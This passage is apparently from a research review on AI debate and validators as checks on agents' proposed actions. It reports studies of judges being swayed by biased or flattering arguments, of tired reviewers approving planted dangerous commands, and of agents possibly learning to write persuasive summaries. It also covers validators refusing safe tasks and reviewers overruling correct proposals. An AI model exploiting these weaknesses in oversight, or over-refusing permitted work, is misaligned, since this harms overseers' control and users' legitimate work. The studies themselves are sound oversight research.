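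When an action's outcome is uncertain, a judge's verdict is hard to score. Suppose an agent proposes to move a database at noon, with a 2% chance of an outage. Whether an outage follows doesn't show whether the judge was right to approve the move. Over 100 moves, a judge who approves a 2% risk each time will cause two outages on average, and one who approves a 4% risk will cause four, but chance alone could easily produce that difference. Kenton and colleagues expect that persuasive or flattering arguments will also be harder to tell from sound ones when no objective answer exists.

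Even programming problems can have an unclear standard of correctness. In an earlier experiment by Elasky and colleagues, debate seemed to raise the judge's rate of false approvals to 90%, from 30% when the judge saw only the answer. They traced this to faults in the tests and instructions. One task required counting both the first and last dates of a range, so the correct answer for January 1 to January 10 was ten days, but the test's expected answer was nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge's approvals of them counted as errors. An automated review found problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks. A company's rules about what its agents may do are likely to be vaguer than the instructions for a programming exercise.

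Between a quarter and two fifths of the answers in the three successful pairings were wrong, but harmful proposals should be much rarer. After debate, the larger Qwen pairing's judge rejected about 67% of wrong answers and 4.6% of correct ones. At those rates, if five of 10,000 proposals were harmful, it would stop about three of the harmful ones and block about 460 good ones.

Elasky and colleagues haven't yet tested debates over research plans or long sequences of actions by coding agents. They recommend that before using debate on a new kind of task, people compare the critic and the judge on a small sample with known answers and read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. For actions, that sample would have to come from past proposals whose results are known. It would include few blocked proposals, because nobody finds out what a blocked action would have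 done.

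## Experiments with human judges

Debate was originally proposed with people as judges, but it didn't help them in the first tests. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, found that seeing one argument for each of two answers didn't make readers more accurate. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same group found that adding counter-arguments didn't help either. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, then had people with debating experience argue about stories that the judge couldn't read. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. With GPT-4 as the debater, there was no difference between debate and consultancy.

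### Correcting a wrong belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports on 507 decisions by paid online participants. The debates covered ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as 3D-printed organs and supersonic aircraft.

Participants first chose between two general statements, for instance that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. Their answers showed whether they started with a correct or mistaken belief. They then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In one pair, about US policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the government banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and gave up. In debate, two copies of Claude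 Opus 4.5 each defended a different statement in three turns of at most 100 words, and the participants chose again. In consultancy, a single copy defended one of the statements, true or false, and answered the participant's questions.

| Session | Starting belief | Judges | Right before | Right after | Corrected | Misled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Correct | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 6 | 2 |
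| Debate | Mistaken | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 13 | 2 |
| Consultancy | Correct | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% | 10 | 11 |
| Consultancy | Mistaken | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% | 6 | 7 |

Overall, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and the nine-point difference between the final scores could easily be chance in groups of this size. The changes of mind are better evidence. After debate, 19 people switched from a wrong answer to the right one and 4 did the reverse, compared with 16 and 18 after consultancy.

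Even so, people who started with a mistaken belief were wrong more often than right after the debate. A reviewer who is sure that staging and production are separate might likewise approve the deletion despite hearing a good objection.

Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73, compared with 58 to 68 in debates. The same could happen when an agent explains its own proposal to a reviewer who hears nobody else.

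Carro and colleagues tested another group on a related question that the debate hadn't covered. After the debate about US policy, for example, they might ask whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% on the new question, which is too close to guessing to show that the correction carried over.

The instructions forbade participants to look anything up, so they had to decide from the debate alone. Someone reviewing a proposed deletion could open the record, which should make a good objection more useful. But the questions in the experiment were simple and factual, while a proposed action may depend on a long chain of technical steps. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts check them.

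The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The models had probably met many of the facts in training, so they had less to learn from the debaters than people did. This fits what Elasky and colleagues found, that a critic helps only when it is better than the judge at recognising correct answers.

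### Judging the style instead of the evidence

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way a debater argues can sway people. Each of 369 participants judged one AI debate about a short detective story they had not read. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect.

There were 68 debates about four stories. In four of the debates, both sides argued plainly. In the other 64, one side's arguments appealed to a cognitive bias (a systematic error in judgment), such as mistaking length or technical language for quality. Both sides still had to stick to the story's facts. The biased style supported the true accusation as often as the false one, so if it had no effect, people should have chosen the biased side half the time.

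Judges sided with the biased debater in 174 of 297 cases, or 59%. Liu and colleagues estimate the shift toward that debater at 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. Among the 196 people who explained their choice in writing, 62% sided with the biased debater. The estimates for the four biases ranged from 7 to 11 points, but there were too few people per bias to establish an effect for any one of them.

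Ordinary rhetoric might have a smaller effect, because the researchers kept a biased debate only if it moved at least one of six AI models towards the biased side and none away from it. A model trained against human judges could have a larger effect, since it would learn which styles work. The proofs for debate don't cover human errors such as this predictable lean.

Eight people explained their verdict on a biased debate by pointing to a contradiction in somebody's account. Two of them sided with the biased debater, compared with 119 of the other 188. But all eight had the easiest of the four stories, in which most people found the culprit whatever they relied on, so this is weak evidence that reviewers should look for contradictions.

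Noticing the bias didn't help people identify the culprit either. The 88 participants who could say afterwards which side was biased had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants. But they identified the culprit correctly 52% of the time, compared with 51% for the others. A biased argument can be correct, so a judge who discounts it will sometimes reject the right answer.

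Speaking order seemed to matter more than style. People were right 63% of the time when the true accusation came first and 41% when it came second. However, the speaking order was the same in every debate about a given story, and the stories differed greatly in difficulty. With only four stories, the true accusation may simply have come first in the two easier ones. Whether order affects judges is worth settling for debates over proposed actions, because the proponent normally speaks first.

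### What a quick decision can rely on

Participants in the detective study were right only about half of the time, even when both sides argued plainly. The study had no group without a debate, so it doesn't show whether debate helped them. Together, the two studies suggest that a short debate can correct a person when it supplies a missing fact, but that the style of argument can undo much of the benefit. Nobody has tested whether the 8.6-point shift applies to the science debates, but if it did, a biased defence of the false statement would cancel about half of the 16-point gain.

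An operator might try to deal with this by accepting only confident verdicts and escalating the rest. This rule would have helped in the science debates. Of the participants who judged alone or later discussed the debate in groups, 61% chose the correct answer after reading it. Among those whose confidence was at least 85, 75% were correct. But they made up only 28% of the judges, so the operator would have had to escalate 72% of the cases, and a quarter of the accepted verdicts would still have been wrong. The rule would have failed in the detective debates, where people who gave one of the two highest confidence ratings were correct less than half of the time.

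Both studies tested people who read with some care, not people in a hurry. The science debates were short, at no more than 600 words, or about two and a half minutes of reading. But Carro and colleagues excluded participants who finished too quickly, and Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute and made everyone spend a minimum time on each speech.

The 2023 experiment shows how ending a debate too early can lead to mistakes. Judges decided when to stop, and each extra round slightly lowered their score. In 33% of the mistakes, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, so the debaters could not respond to the reasoning behind the verdict. A reviewer who changes their mind should probably hear one more reply before deciding.

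People have some sense of when they are likely to be wrong. In the two-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, judges had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain. At first, the scoring rewarded them for abstaining unless they were at least 60% sure. When the researchers raised this threshold to 75%, wrong answers after the counter-arguments fell from 20.7% to 13.3%, and right answers fell from 72.2% to 64.7%. About half of the additional abstentions therefore replaced wrong answers, although only about a fifth of all answers had been wrong. If abstentions were escalated to a second reviewer, that reviewer would receive a much higher share of difficult cases than a random sample would contain.

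Studies have directly measured the effect of time pressure on people taking advice from AI, but not on people judging debates. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a pathology experiment with 28 participants. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI's estimate and 1 means adopting it, their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. The increase is modest, but *Offloading Score* (2026), a paper on measuring reliance on AI, cites seven studies as robust evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on outside tools.

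In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision rejected more of the wrong AI advice, but also more of the correct advice. For a reviewer of proposed actions, this would mean fewer false approvals and more false blocks. Participants chose how long to take, so part of the pattern may be due to their spending longer on harder cases.

### Whether several judges are worth it

Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups judge better than individuals. After collecting individual answers, they sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes, so the members of a group voted independently. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to the votes of more confident people, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest result for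 human judges in the study.

Most of this gain came from the debate itself. The same people, scored individually, improved by 13 points, compared with 19 for the groups. Voting helps because two people can outvote a third who makes a mistake. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 65% of the time. Voting makes matters worse if each is right only 40% of the time, because the majority is then right only 35% of the time.

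A panel therefore offers little protection against a mistake that most of its members share. When most people in a group started with a mistaken general belief, the majority was right 19% of the time before the debate and 42% after it. Voting would also fail to correct for a biased argument that sways everyone in the same direction.

Discussion did not measurably improve the judges' accuracy. Many of the people counted in the voting groups discussed the debate after giving their individual answers. In one version, small groups talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. In another version, one person talked with two AI models, and accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could also be chance. If an operator has more human time available, independent verdicts therefore look like a better use of it than a meeting.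 They needn't delay the decision much, because three people can read the same 600 words at once. Using three judges takes about seven and a half minutes of working time instead of two and a half, which is reasonable for the deletion of a customer database but far too much for every command an agent issues.

Discussion made some panels of AI judges less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. When they didn't have to agree, a copy that alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a copy that alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed different models and personas. Increasing a panel from three to seven judges made no reliable difference.

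### Attention over many decisions

Participants in these two studies judged one debate each, apart from a practice round in the detective study, whereas someone supervising an agent may have to make dozens of decisions in a day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at it. It is a position paper that draws on existing research and reports no new experiment.

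Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce more plans, tool calls and explanations than a person can follow, so approving them becomes routine. People also get less practice at doing the task themselves, so they are poorly prepared to notice when something unusual happens. Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, agents may learn to write confident summaries that tired people accept.

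They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. That is a good reason to think authorising actions is harder, but it doesn't show that people lose skill by doing it. Their evidence of skill loss comes from research into other uses of AI, including signs of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model.

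Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has the most direct measurement of how closely people attend to an agent's commands. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

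This decline fits approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. But a decline within one session can't show a lasting loss of skill. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because more than four in five testers approved the command even early on. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing manual approval with an automated check.

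People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who reviewed an agent's actions as they came up approved 96 of the 238 (40%) that went beyond their instructions. Approval rates for harmful actions evidently depend heavily on the task and on what the prompt shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt hadn't made clear what the command would do.

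None of these figures isolates the effect of a deadline. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they sometimes skipped reviews when short of time, and participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) prioritized finishing the task over understanding how the AI produced its output. These accounts are consistent with the pathology result but don't show how many harmful actions people approve because they are in a hurry.

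Adding a debate to every prompt could make the problem worse. Fifty debates of 600 words total 30,000 words, or about two hours of reading, and people who skim a one-line command will probably skim a debate about it too. Debating an agent's plan may work better. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its permission requests. Some of the plan rejections must be matters of taste, and most individual commands are probably safe, but the difference suggests that people think about a plan before approving it.

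Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies that could apply to the judge of a debate. One is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. Participants in the science debates did this, so the gains in those debates may not carry over to reviewers who read the arguments first. Another is to plant known errors among the proposals, which would also give the operator a direct estimate of the false approval rate. A reviewer who misses one is due for a break or a change of task. They also recommend that the reviewer be someone who doesn't benefit from the approval, but with coding agents, the person who clicks "approve" is usually waiting for the work to be finished.

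## Experiments in which models debate an action before it is taken

In a few systems, models discuss a proposed action before it is taken, and their verdict decides whether a robot does a chore or a trading program buys a share. These systems provide the most direct evidence on debates over actions, but all the controlled tests used simulated homes or portfolios.

### A household robot's instructions

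*MADRA* (Wang, Zhao and Zhang, 2025) has language models debate whether a household robot should follow an instruction. Three debaters, with no assigned sides, each label the instruction safe or unsafe, name the risks and give a reason. A fourth model, the critical agent, scores each assessment out of 100. Sound logic, correct identification of risks and good evidence count for 30% each, and clarity for 10%. An assessment loses evidence points if it relies on something the instruction doesn't mention, such as a broken wire. The debaters then read one another's assessments, along with the scores and comments, and revise their own.

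The debate ends when all three debaters agree. If they still disagree after the maximum number of rounds, the majority decides. The critical agent has no vote. Three debaters choosing between two labels always produce a majority, so the system never escalates a decision to a person, even when the debaters split two to one over the risk of an explosion.

In one example, the instruction is to microwave an egg. One debater calls this normal cooking, and the other two warn that the egg may explode. The critical agent gives them 48, 79 and 91 points. The first debater then changes its verdict, citing the critical agent's analysis, and the debate ends after one round with the right answer. In its next set of scores, the critical agent miscalculates 30% of 25 as 24.5. The error does no harm because the debaters already agree, but in a closer case they might defer to a wrong score.

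Wang and colleagues tested MADRA on two sets of instructions. One was SafeAgentBench, an existing benchmark that runs in a simulated home called AI2-THOR. They wrote the other, SafeAware-VH, for the VirtualHome simulator. It has 400 unsafe instructions, such as microwaving a metal spoon, and 400 similar but safe ones, such as microwaving a ceramic cup.

In the paper's main comparison, MADRA rejected 92% of unsafe tasks and the robot completed 73% of safe ones. A single model with a safety prompt rejected 85% of unsafe tasks, but it refused up to 40% of safe instructions, and the robot completed only 32% of safe tasks. Robots with no separate safety check completed about 48% to 68% of safe tasks and rejected fewer than 10% of unsafe ones.

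The paper also compares the two methods across eight models, five of which appear here.

| Model | Unsafe rejected, safety prompt | Unsafe rejected, MADRA | Safe refused, safety prompt | Safe refused, MADRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.7% | 92.1% | 45.6% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.1% | 91.2% | 31.5% | 8.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90.7% | 90.7% | 33.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4o | 92.9% | 96.8% | 23.8% | 15.3% |
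| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 92.4% | 20.1% | 15.3% |

For most models, debate helped mainly by reducing false blocks. The benefit was smallest for GPT-4o and the two Gemini models, which refused fewer safe tasks without debate, so debate may add less for today's much stronger models. False blocks remained common even with debate. At GPT-4o's rate, a robot given 20 safe instructions a day would wrongly refuse about three of them.

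The 73% completion rate looks like a best case. A robot can fail a safe task because the debate blocks it or because its planning goes wrong. With no safety check, the same planning system running on GPT-4o completed 74.3% of safe tasks in AI2-THOR and 80.3% in VirtualHome. If the debate blocked 15.3% of safe tasks, and the blocked tasks were no harder than the rest, completion would fall to about 63% and 68%. In a comparison of ten model combinations, completion ranged from 43.6% to 70.3%. The combination that reached 70.3% rejected only 82.6% of unsafe tasks.

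### How much the debate contributed

Some of MADRA's advantage may come from its prompt, which instructs debaters to treat normal use of household items as safe and never to assume the worst. A single model with the same prompt might also refuse fewer safe tasks.

The debaters agreed from the start on 62% of instructions, so the debate could change the verdict on at most 38%. They agreed on 77% after one round, 88% after two and 95% after three. Wang and colleagues report that rejections of unsafe tasks rose sharply over the first two rounds while rejections of safe tasks fell. These changes are better evidence that the debate helped than the comparison with the safety prompt, because the debaters' own instructions stayed the same between rounds.

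When the researchers removed the critical agent, rejection rates fluctuated from round to round and debaters tended to follow the majority. Including it improved performance by about 5%. They conclude that this role needs a capable model, but some of their results don't support this. With one team of debaters in VirtualHome, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o mini as the critical agent raised the rejection rate for safe tasks from 12.2% to 29.5% and lowered it for unsafe tasks from 93.5% to 92.0%.

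The debaters also judge only the wording of the instruction, before the robot has made a plan. They can't check whether a mug has a metal rim, and nobody debates the plan the robot then produces. The prompt tells them to treat an instruction as safe if its danger isn't on a fixed list. The listed dangers to people are fire, electric shock, explosion, poisoning, slipping and missing valuables, so a debater that followed the prompt would approve an instruction to leave a knife within a child's reach.

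A debate over a complex instruction took 10 to 15 seconds and cost about 5 cents with GPT-4o, or a quarter of a cent with GPT-4o mini. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend the method for infrequent, high-stakes decisions.

### Arguing over a trade

In *TradingAgents*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave the debaters opposing sides in a system that imitates a trading firm. Several models write reports on a company's finances, news coverage, popularity with investors and share price. A bullish model then argues for investing and a bearish one argues against it for a set number of rounds, and a facilitator picks the prevailing view. A trader model uses the result to propose a trade. Three more models, one favouring risk, one cautious and one neutral, discuss the proposal, also for a set number of rounds. A fund manager model makes any final adjustments and approves the trade.

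The bullish and bearish models argue before there is a specific proposal, so the later discussion of risk is closer to a debate over an action. Because each prediction took 11 calls to language models and more than 20 to other tools, the test covered only the first three months of 2024.

In a replay of that period, the system made 23% to 27% on Apple, Alphabet and Amazon shares. The best of five simple strategies, which included buying and holding the shares, made 2% to 17%. These results are now mainly of historical interest. They don't isolate the effect of the debate, because the simple strategies also lacked the rest of the system. Nguyen and Pham (2026) found in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* that the test met only one of their five minimum standards. The test covered a single short, favourable period and ignored trading costs.

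Later tests were less favorable. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested TradingAgents on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, and compared six months of 2021 with six months of 2024 in which the market rose by about the same amount. The system's return was 50% lower in the later period, and its Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, was 56% lower. The model's training data probably included what happened in 2021. When the researchers altered the news, prices and other inputs, 69% of the system's predictions stayed the same, which also suggests that it was partly recalling past events. The other four systems tested changed their predictions even less often.

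A live test avoids this problem, which is one reason *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents, treats replays of past markets as weaker evidence. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran a version of TradingAgents on live prices with simulated money for two months and compared it with a single agent that remembers its past trades. The returns below come from majority votes across five underlying models.

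| Asset | Debating system | Single agent | Buy and hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla | −0.4% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| BioMarin | 1.2% | −5.5% | −6.9% |
| Bitcoin | −7.3% | −2.2% | 0.7% |
| Ether | −9.9% | −2.0% | 18.6% |

The debating system did better than the single agent only on BioMarin. Two months of trading in four assets is a small sample, and the systems differed in other ways besides the debate. Results also depended heavily on the model. The debating system lost 38.7% on Tesla with GPT-4.1 and gained 21.9% with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

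A debate also uses more computation than a single answer, so a fair comparison should account for the extra computation. *PACE* (2026), a paper on such comparisons, cites earlier work in which simple methods matched complex agent systems on a programming benchmark at lower cost.

### Separating debate from averaging

*Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (Huang, Alrassan and colleagues, 2026) came closest to isolating the effect of debate. Its agents use one quarter's data to divide money among a set of shares, which they hold for the next quarter. The main tests replayed 35 such decisions from 2021 to 2025. The useful comparison is between averaging several specialist agents' proposals and having the agents criticise one another, revise their proposals and submit them to a judge.

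One round of debate significantly reduced the portfolios' volatility and their largest losses, partly because it left more money in cash. Returns tended to be lower than with averaging. In a smaller test on three decisions, the largest fall from a peak averaged 9.7% with a single agent, 8.6% with averaging and 5.3% with debate. Returns were almost the same with averaging (2.4%) and debate (2.5%). The models may have memorized some of these market movements in training, and three decisions are too few to establish much.

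Better arguments didn't lead to better trades. Huang and colleagues had a model score the agents' reasoning for logic, evidence, attention to alternatives and causal claims. More detailed prompts raised the average score from 0.72 to 0.84, but across 210 runs the scores had almost no relationship with returns. The researchers point out that keeping money in cash is easy to defend even when investing would earn more. A judge of other actions could have the same problem, since a call to wait for more information is hard to refute and can block a good proposal.

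The agents' proposals also became too similar. In a debate with four agents and five rounds, the agents first proposed holding between 10% and 50% in cash, but by the last round they all proposed 55% to 61%. Most of the convergence happened in the first revision, so a lower limit on rounds would have prevented only part of it. These longer debates lost 0.3% on average, although the researchers ran them on only two decisions.

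Huang and colleagues then limited how far an agent could move from its original proposal. When two agents converged too quickly, they had to revise again and could change their portfolios by at most 10%. This raised the average Sharpe ratio by 0.14, but the benefit nearly disappeared when the researchers added a third agent. Milder instructions to keep disagreeing had no measurable effect. An operator could try a similar limit in debates over other actions, but that would also stop an agent from fully correcting a bad proposal.

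Delay can change the value of a trade. Nguyen and Pham estimate that each round takes one to three seconds and that prices can move against the trader by 0.05% to 0.2% during a two-round debate. On a $10,000 trade, that is a loss of $5 to $20, which may exceed what the debate gains. Huang and colleagues' longer debates took 7 to 13 minutes and cost $5 to $8 each. That time and expense are reasonable for a quarterly decision but not for one made every minute.

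### Judging a text instead of an action

Some safety systems use debate to decide whether a piece of text is harmful. In *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026), an attacker argues that a model's reply is unsafe and a defender argues that it is acceptable, usually for two rounds. Both receive relevant passages from a written policy. A judge gives the reply two scores from 1 to 3, one for breaking the policy and one for the practical threat it poses. The reply is classed as unsafe if the scores total 5 or 6, borderline if they total 4, and safe if they total less.

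Debate added little to CourtGuard's accuracy. Across eight sets of test cases, CourtGuard averaged 87% with GPT-OSS-20B, against 86% for several agents voting without debate. With Llama 3 70B, debate, voting and a single judge told to reason all averaged 86%. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer benefit in cost. Its debate between small models agreed with human reviewers nearly as well as GPT-4o did alone, at 46% of the price.

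A judge of text can see all of what it is judging, and human reviewers can label the same text to provide a correct answer. The effect of an action, however, can depend on facts that its description leaves out, as with the PocketOS deletion. This is a difference of degree, because CourtGuard's judge also has to estimate whether a text could lead to real harm. MADRA's debaters see only an instruction, so they are in much the same position as CourtGuard's judge.

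### Evidence from actual use

AI agents already trade with real money. The brokerage Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading by AI agents by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*. Wang and Saxena also reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents. Seven had published code, but none of those releases could place an order. The number of accounts is therefore no evidence of how well debate works.

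*QuantAgents* (2025) reports that a system of several agents earned about 112% on mainland Chinese shares and 98% on Hong Kong shares in live trading from late 2024 to early 2025. Those returns don't show how much the agents' discussions contributed.

Nobody appears to have published measurements of how debate performs as a check on actions in everyday use, such as how many harmful proposals it stops, how many good ones it blocks and how often it reaches a limit without agreement. An operator could start collecting these figures by running debates alongside its existing approval process, without letting them block anything, and comparing each verdict with what happened, including for actions the debate would have stopped.

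## Tests of validators that block too many good proposals

Most of the evidence on false blocks comes from systems without debate, in which a validator reads each proposal and approves or blocks it. These tests can't show whether a debate would have led to better decisions, but they do show the effects of a strict final decision, whether or not a debate comes before it.

On GPT-4o, MADRA's debaters wrongly refused 15% of safe household instructions. Those refusals left the kitchen as it was, but refusing a safe action in a chemical plant with a failed pump can do harm, because conditions get worse while nobody acts.

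### A plant that stops when nobody acts

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) tested language models as operators of a simulated acetone plant. Ordinary controllers hold the plant's temperatures, pressures and liquid levels steady, and an independent safety system shuts the plant down if any of these drifts too far. The model tries to deal with faults before they cause a shutdown. It can propose up to three commands at a time, such as starting a spare pump or reducing the feed, but it can't override the safety system.

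There were 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. With no agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. The researchers compared five arrangements. The first and simplest sends any valid command straight to the plant. The second has an AI validator, a second call to the same model, review the proposal. The third uses rule checks. The agent fills in a form for each command, and an ordinary program checks that the form cites real plant data, names the hazard and follows the operating procedure. The fourth runs a simulated copy of the plant 30 minutes ahead to see what the command would do. The fifth combines the rule checks with a simulation.

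The agent gets feedback after each rejection and can make at most four proposals per decision. If the validator rejects all four, the plant gets no new command. The simulation on its own can instead choose the best imperfect proposal if it looks better than doing nothing.

The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios. In the last row, the agent could decide again every five minutes while a fault lasted. In the other rows, it mostly decided only when a new alarm or pump failure occurred.

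| Model | No validator | AI validator | Simulation | Rule checks | Rule checks and simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

In one scenario, the pump that returns condensed liquid to the distillation column fails. The safety system shuts the plant down about seven minutes later unless somebody starts the spare pump. A validator that blocks the command to start it leaves the plant heading for a shutdown.

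A validator in this position has to compare the risk of the action with the risk of doing nothing. Suppose a proposed command has a 30% chance of ending in a plant stop, while doing nothing has a 95% chance. A validator that refuses anything with a risk above 10% will block the command and make a stop far more likely. The simulation avoided this mistake by also projecting what would happen if the agent did nothing. But it was an exact copy of the plant it was predicting, which no real operator has.

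Approving every proposal isn't safe either. In a scenario with a leaking drum, GPT-5 nano without a validator lowered the target liquid level, which drained the drum faster. The plant stopped 23 minutes into the scenario instead of 46. With the simulation, the agent reduced the feed and kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

A plant stop usually means that the safety system has done its job, and a chemical plant can suffer worse outcomes. Vyas and Mercangöz assume that a stop costs $20,000. Here, a separate system limits the damage from a false block. Without that system, a validator that blocked the right command could let the pressure keep rising.

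### Whether strictness caused the extra stops

With Llama, the plant stopped in 15 scenarios when the AI validator was used, two more than with no validator. The validator may have blocked commands that would have kept the plant running. If it had blocked every command, the plant would have stopped in 18 scenarios, as it did with no agent, so 15 stops are consistent with a validator that blocks too much. They are also consistent with a validator that approves harmful commands, or with chance, because the researchers ran each scenario only once.

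Vyas and Mercangöz sort rejections by cause, but the causes don't show whether the rejected commands would have worked. The simulation mostly rejected commands because it predicted that the plant wouldn't fully recover. The rule checks more often rejected forms with missing procedure steps or with evidence that wasn't in the plant's records. For GPT-5 nano with repeated decisions, Vyas and Mercangöz report that the AI validator made both wrong approvals and wrong rejections, but they didn't measure how often.

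Frequent rejection doesn't seem harmful in itself. In the repeated-decision test, the simulation accepted the agent's first proposal in only 3% of decisions, yet there were five stops instead of nine. The agent could revise its proposal, and the simulation could fall back on an imperfect one.

Some of the benefit of the rule checks probably didn't come from blocking commands. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, Llama without a validator did nothing, so there was no bad command to block. With the rule checks, it started the spare pump within two and a half minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the form and the feedback may have helped the model produce a usable command. That could account for four of the six stops avoided. The planning step may also have differed between arrangements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checks.

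Someone could answer the question by restoring the simulator to the moment of each rejection, carrying out the blocked command and seeing whether the plant stops. Vyas and Mercangöz have published the simulator and the records of every run, so this should be feasible. Some stops would still happen whatever the validator did. In the four scenarios where the condenser loses its cooling, none of the single commands the researchers tried could keep the plant within safe limits.

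The simulated clock also paused while the models deliberated. Qwen3 8B with rule checks and a simulation averaged 398 seconds per decision, almost as long as the plant can run without the return pump, so in a real plant a correct approval would often have come too late.

### When a reviewer may overrule the agent

A reviewer that can replace a proposal can do more damage than one that can only block it. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) measured this damage with two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral Small 24B.

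Each task in the main test has seven people with preferred positions on a map, and seven options. The chosen option must lie within a set distance of one protected person's position. The best option that meets this rule has the smallest total distance to everybody, with some people's distances counting for more. The reviewer sees a proposal that is correct, breaks the rule, or follows the rule but isn't the best option.

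Ali then applied two decision rules to the same reviews. Under broad authority, the reviewer's recommendation becomes the decision. Under an evidence gate, the recommendation becomes the decision only if the reviewer correctly shows that the proposal breaks the rule and that the replacement doesn't. An ordinary program checks the figures. Because the reviews are identical, any difference in the results comes from how much authority the reviewer has.

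Each of the two models changed 85 of 96 correct proposals to worse ones when it had broad authority, and none when it had to pass the gate. The second result is true by definition, since nobody can correctly show that a correct proposal breaks the rule. The experiment adds a measure of how much harm the gate prevented.

The gate also blocks improvements to proposals that are permitted but not the best. This did little harm on the map tasks, where the reviewers rarely found the best option anyway. It did far more harm when the task was to choose a set of public projects that stayed within a budget, served enough people in a protected group and brought the greatest benefit. The table shows, in percentage points, how replacing broad authority with the gate changed the share of final decisions that were the best option.

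| Task and reviewer | Correct proposals | Rule-breaking proposals | Permitted but not the best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Map, Qwen | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Map, Mistral | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Projects, Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Projects, Mistral | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

Whether the gate is worthwhile therefore depends on how often each kind of proposal comes up. Ali weights the effects accordingly:

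Δ = π_C δ_C + π_V δ_V + π_U δ_U

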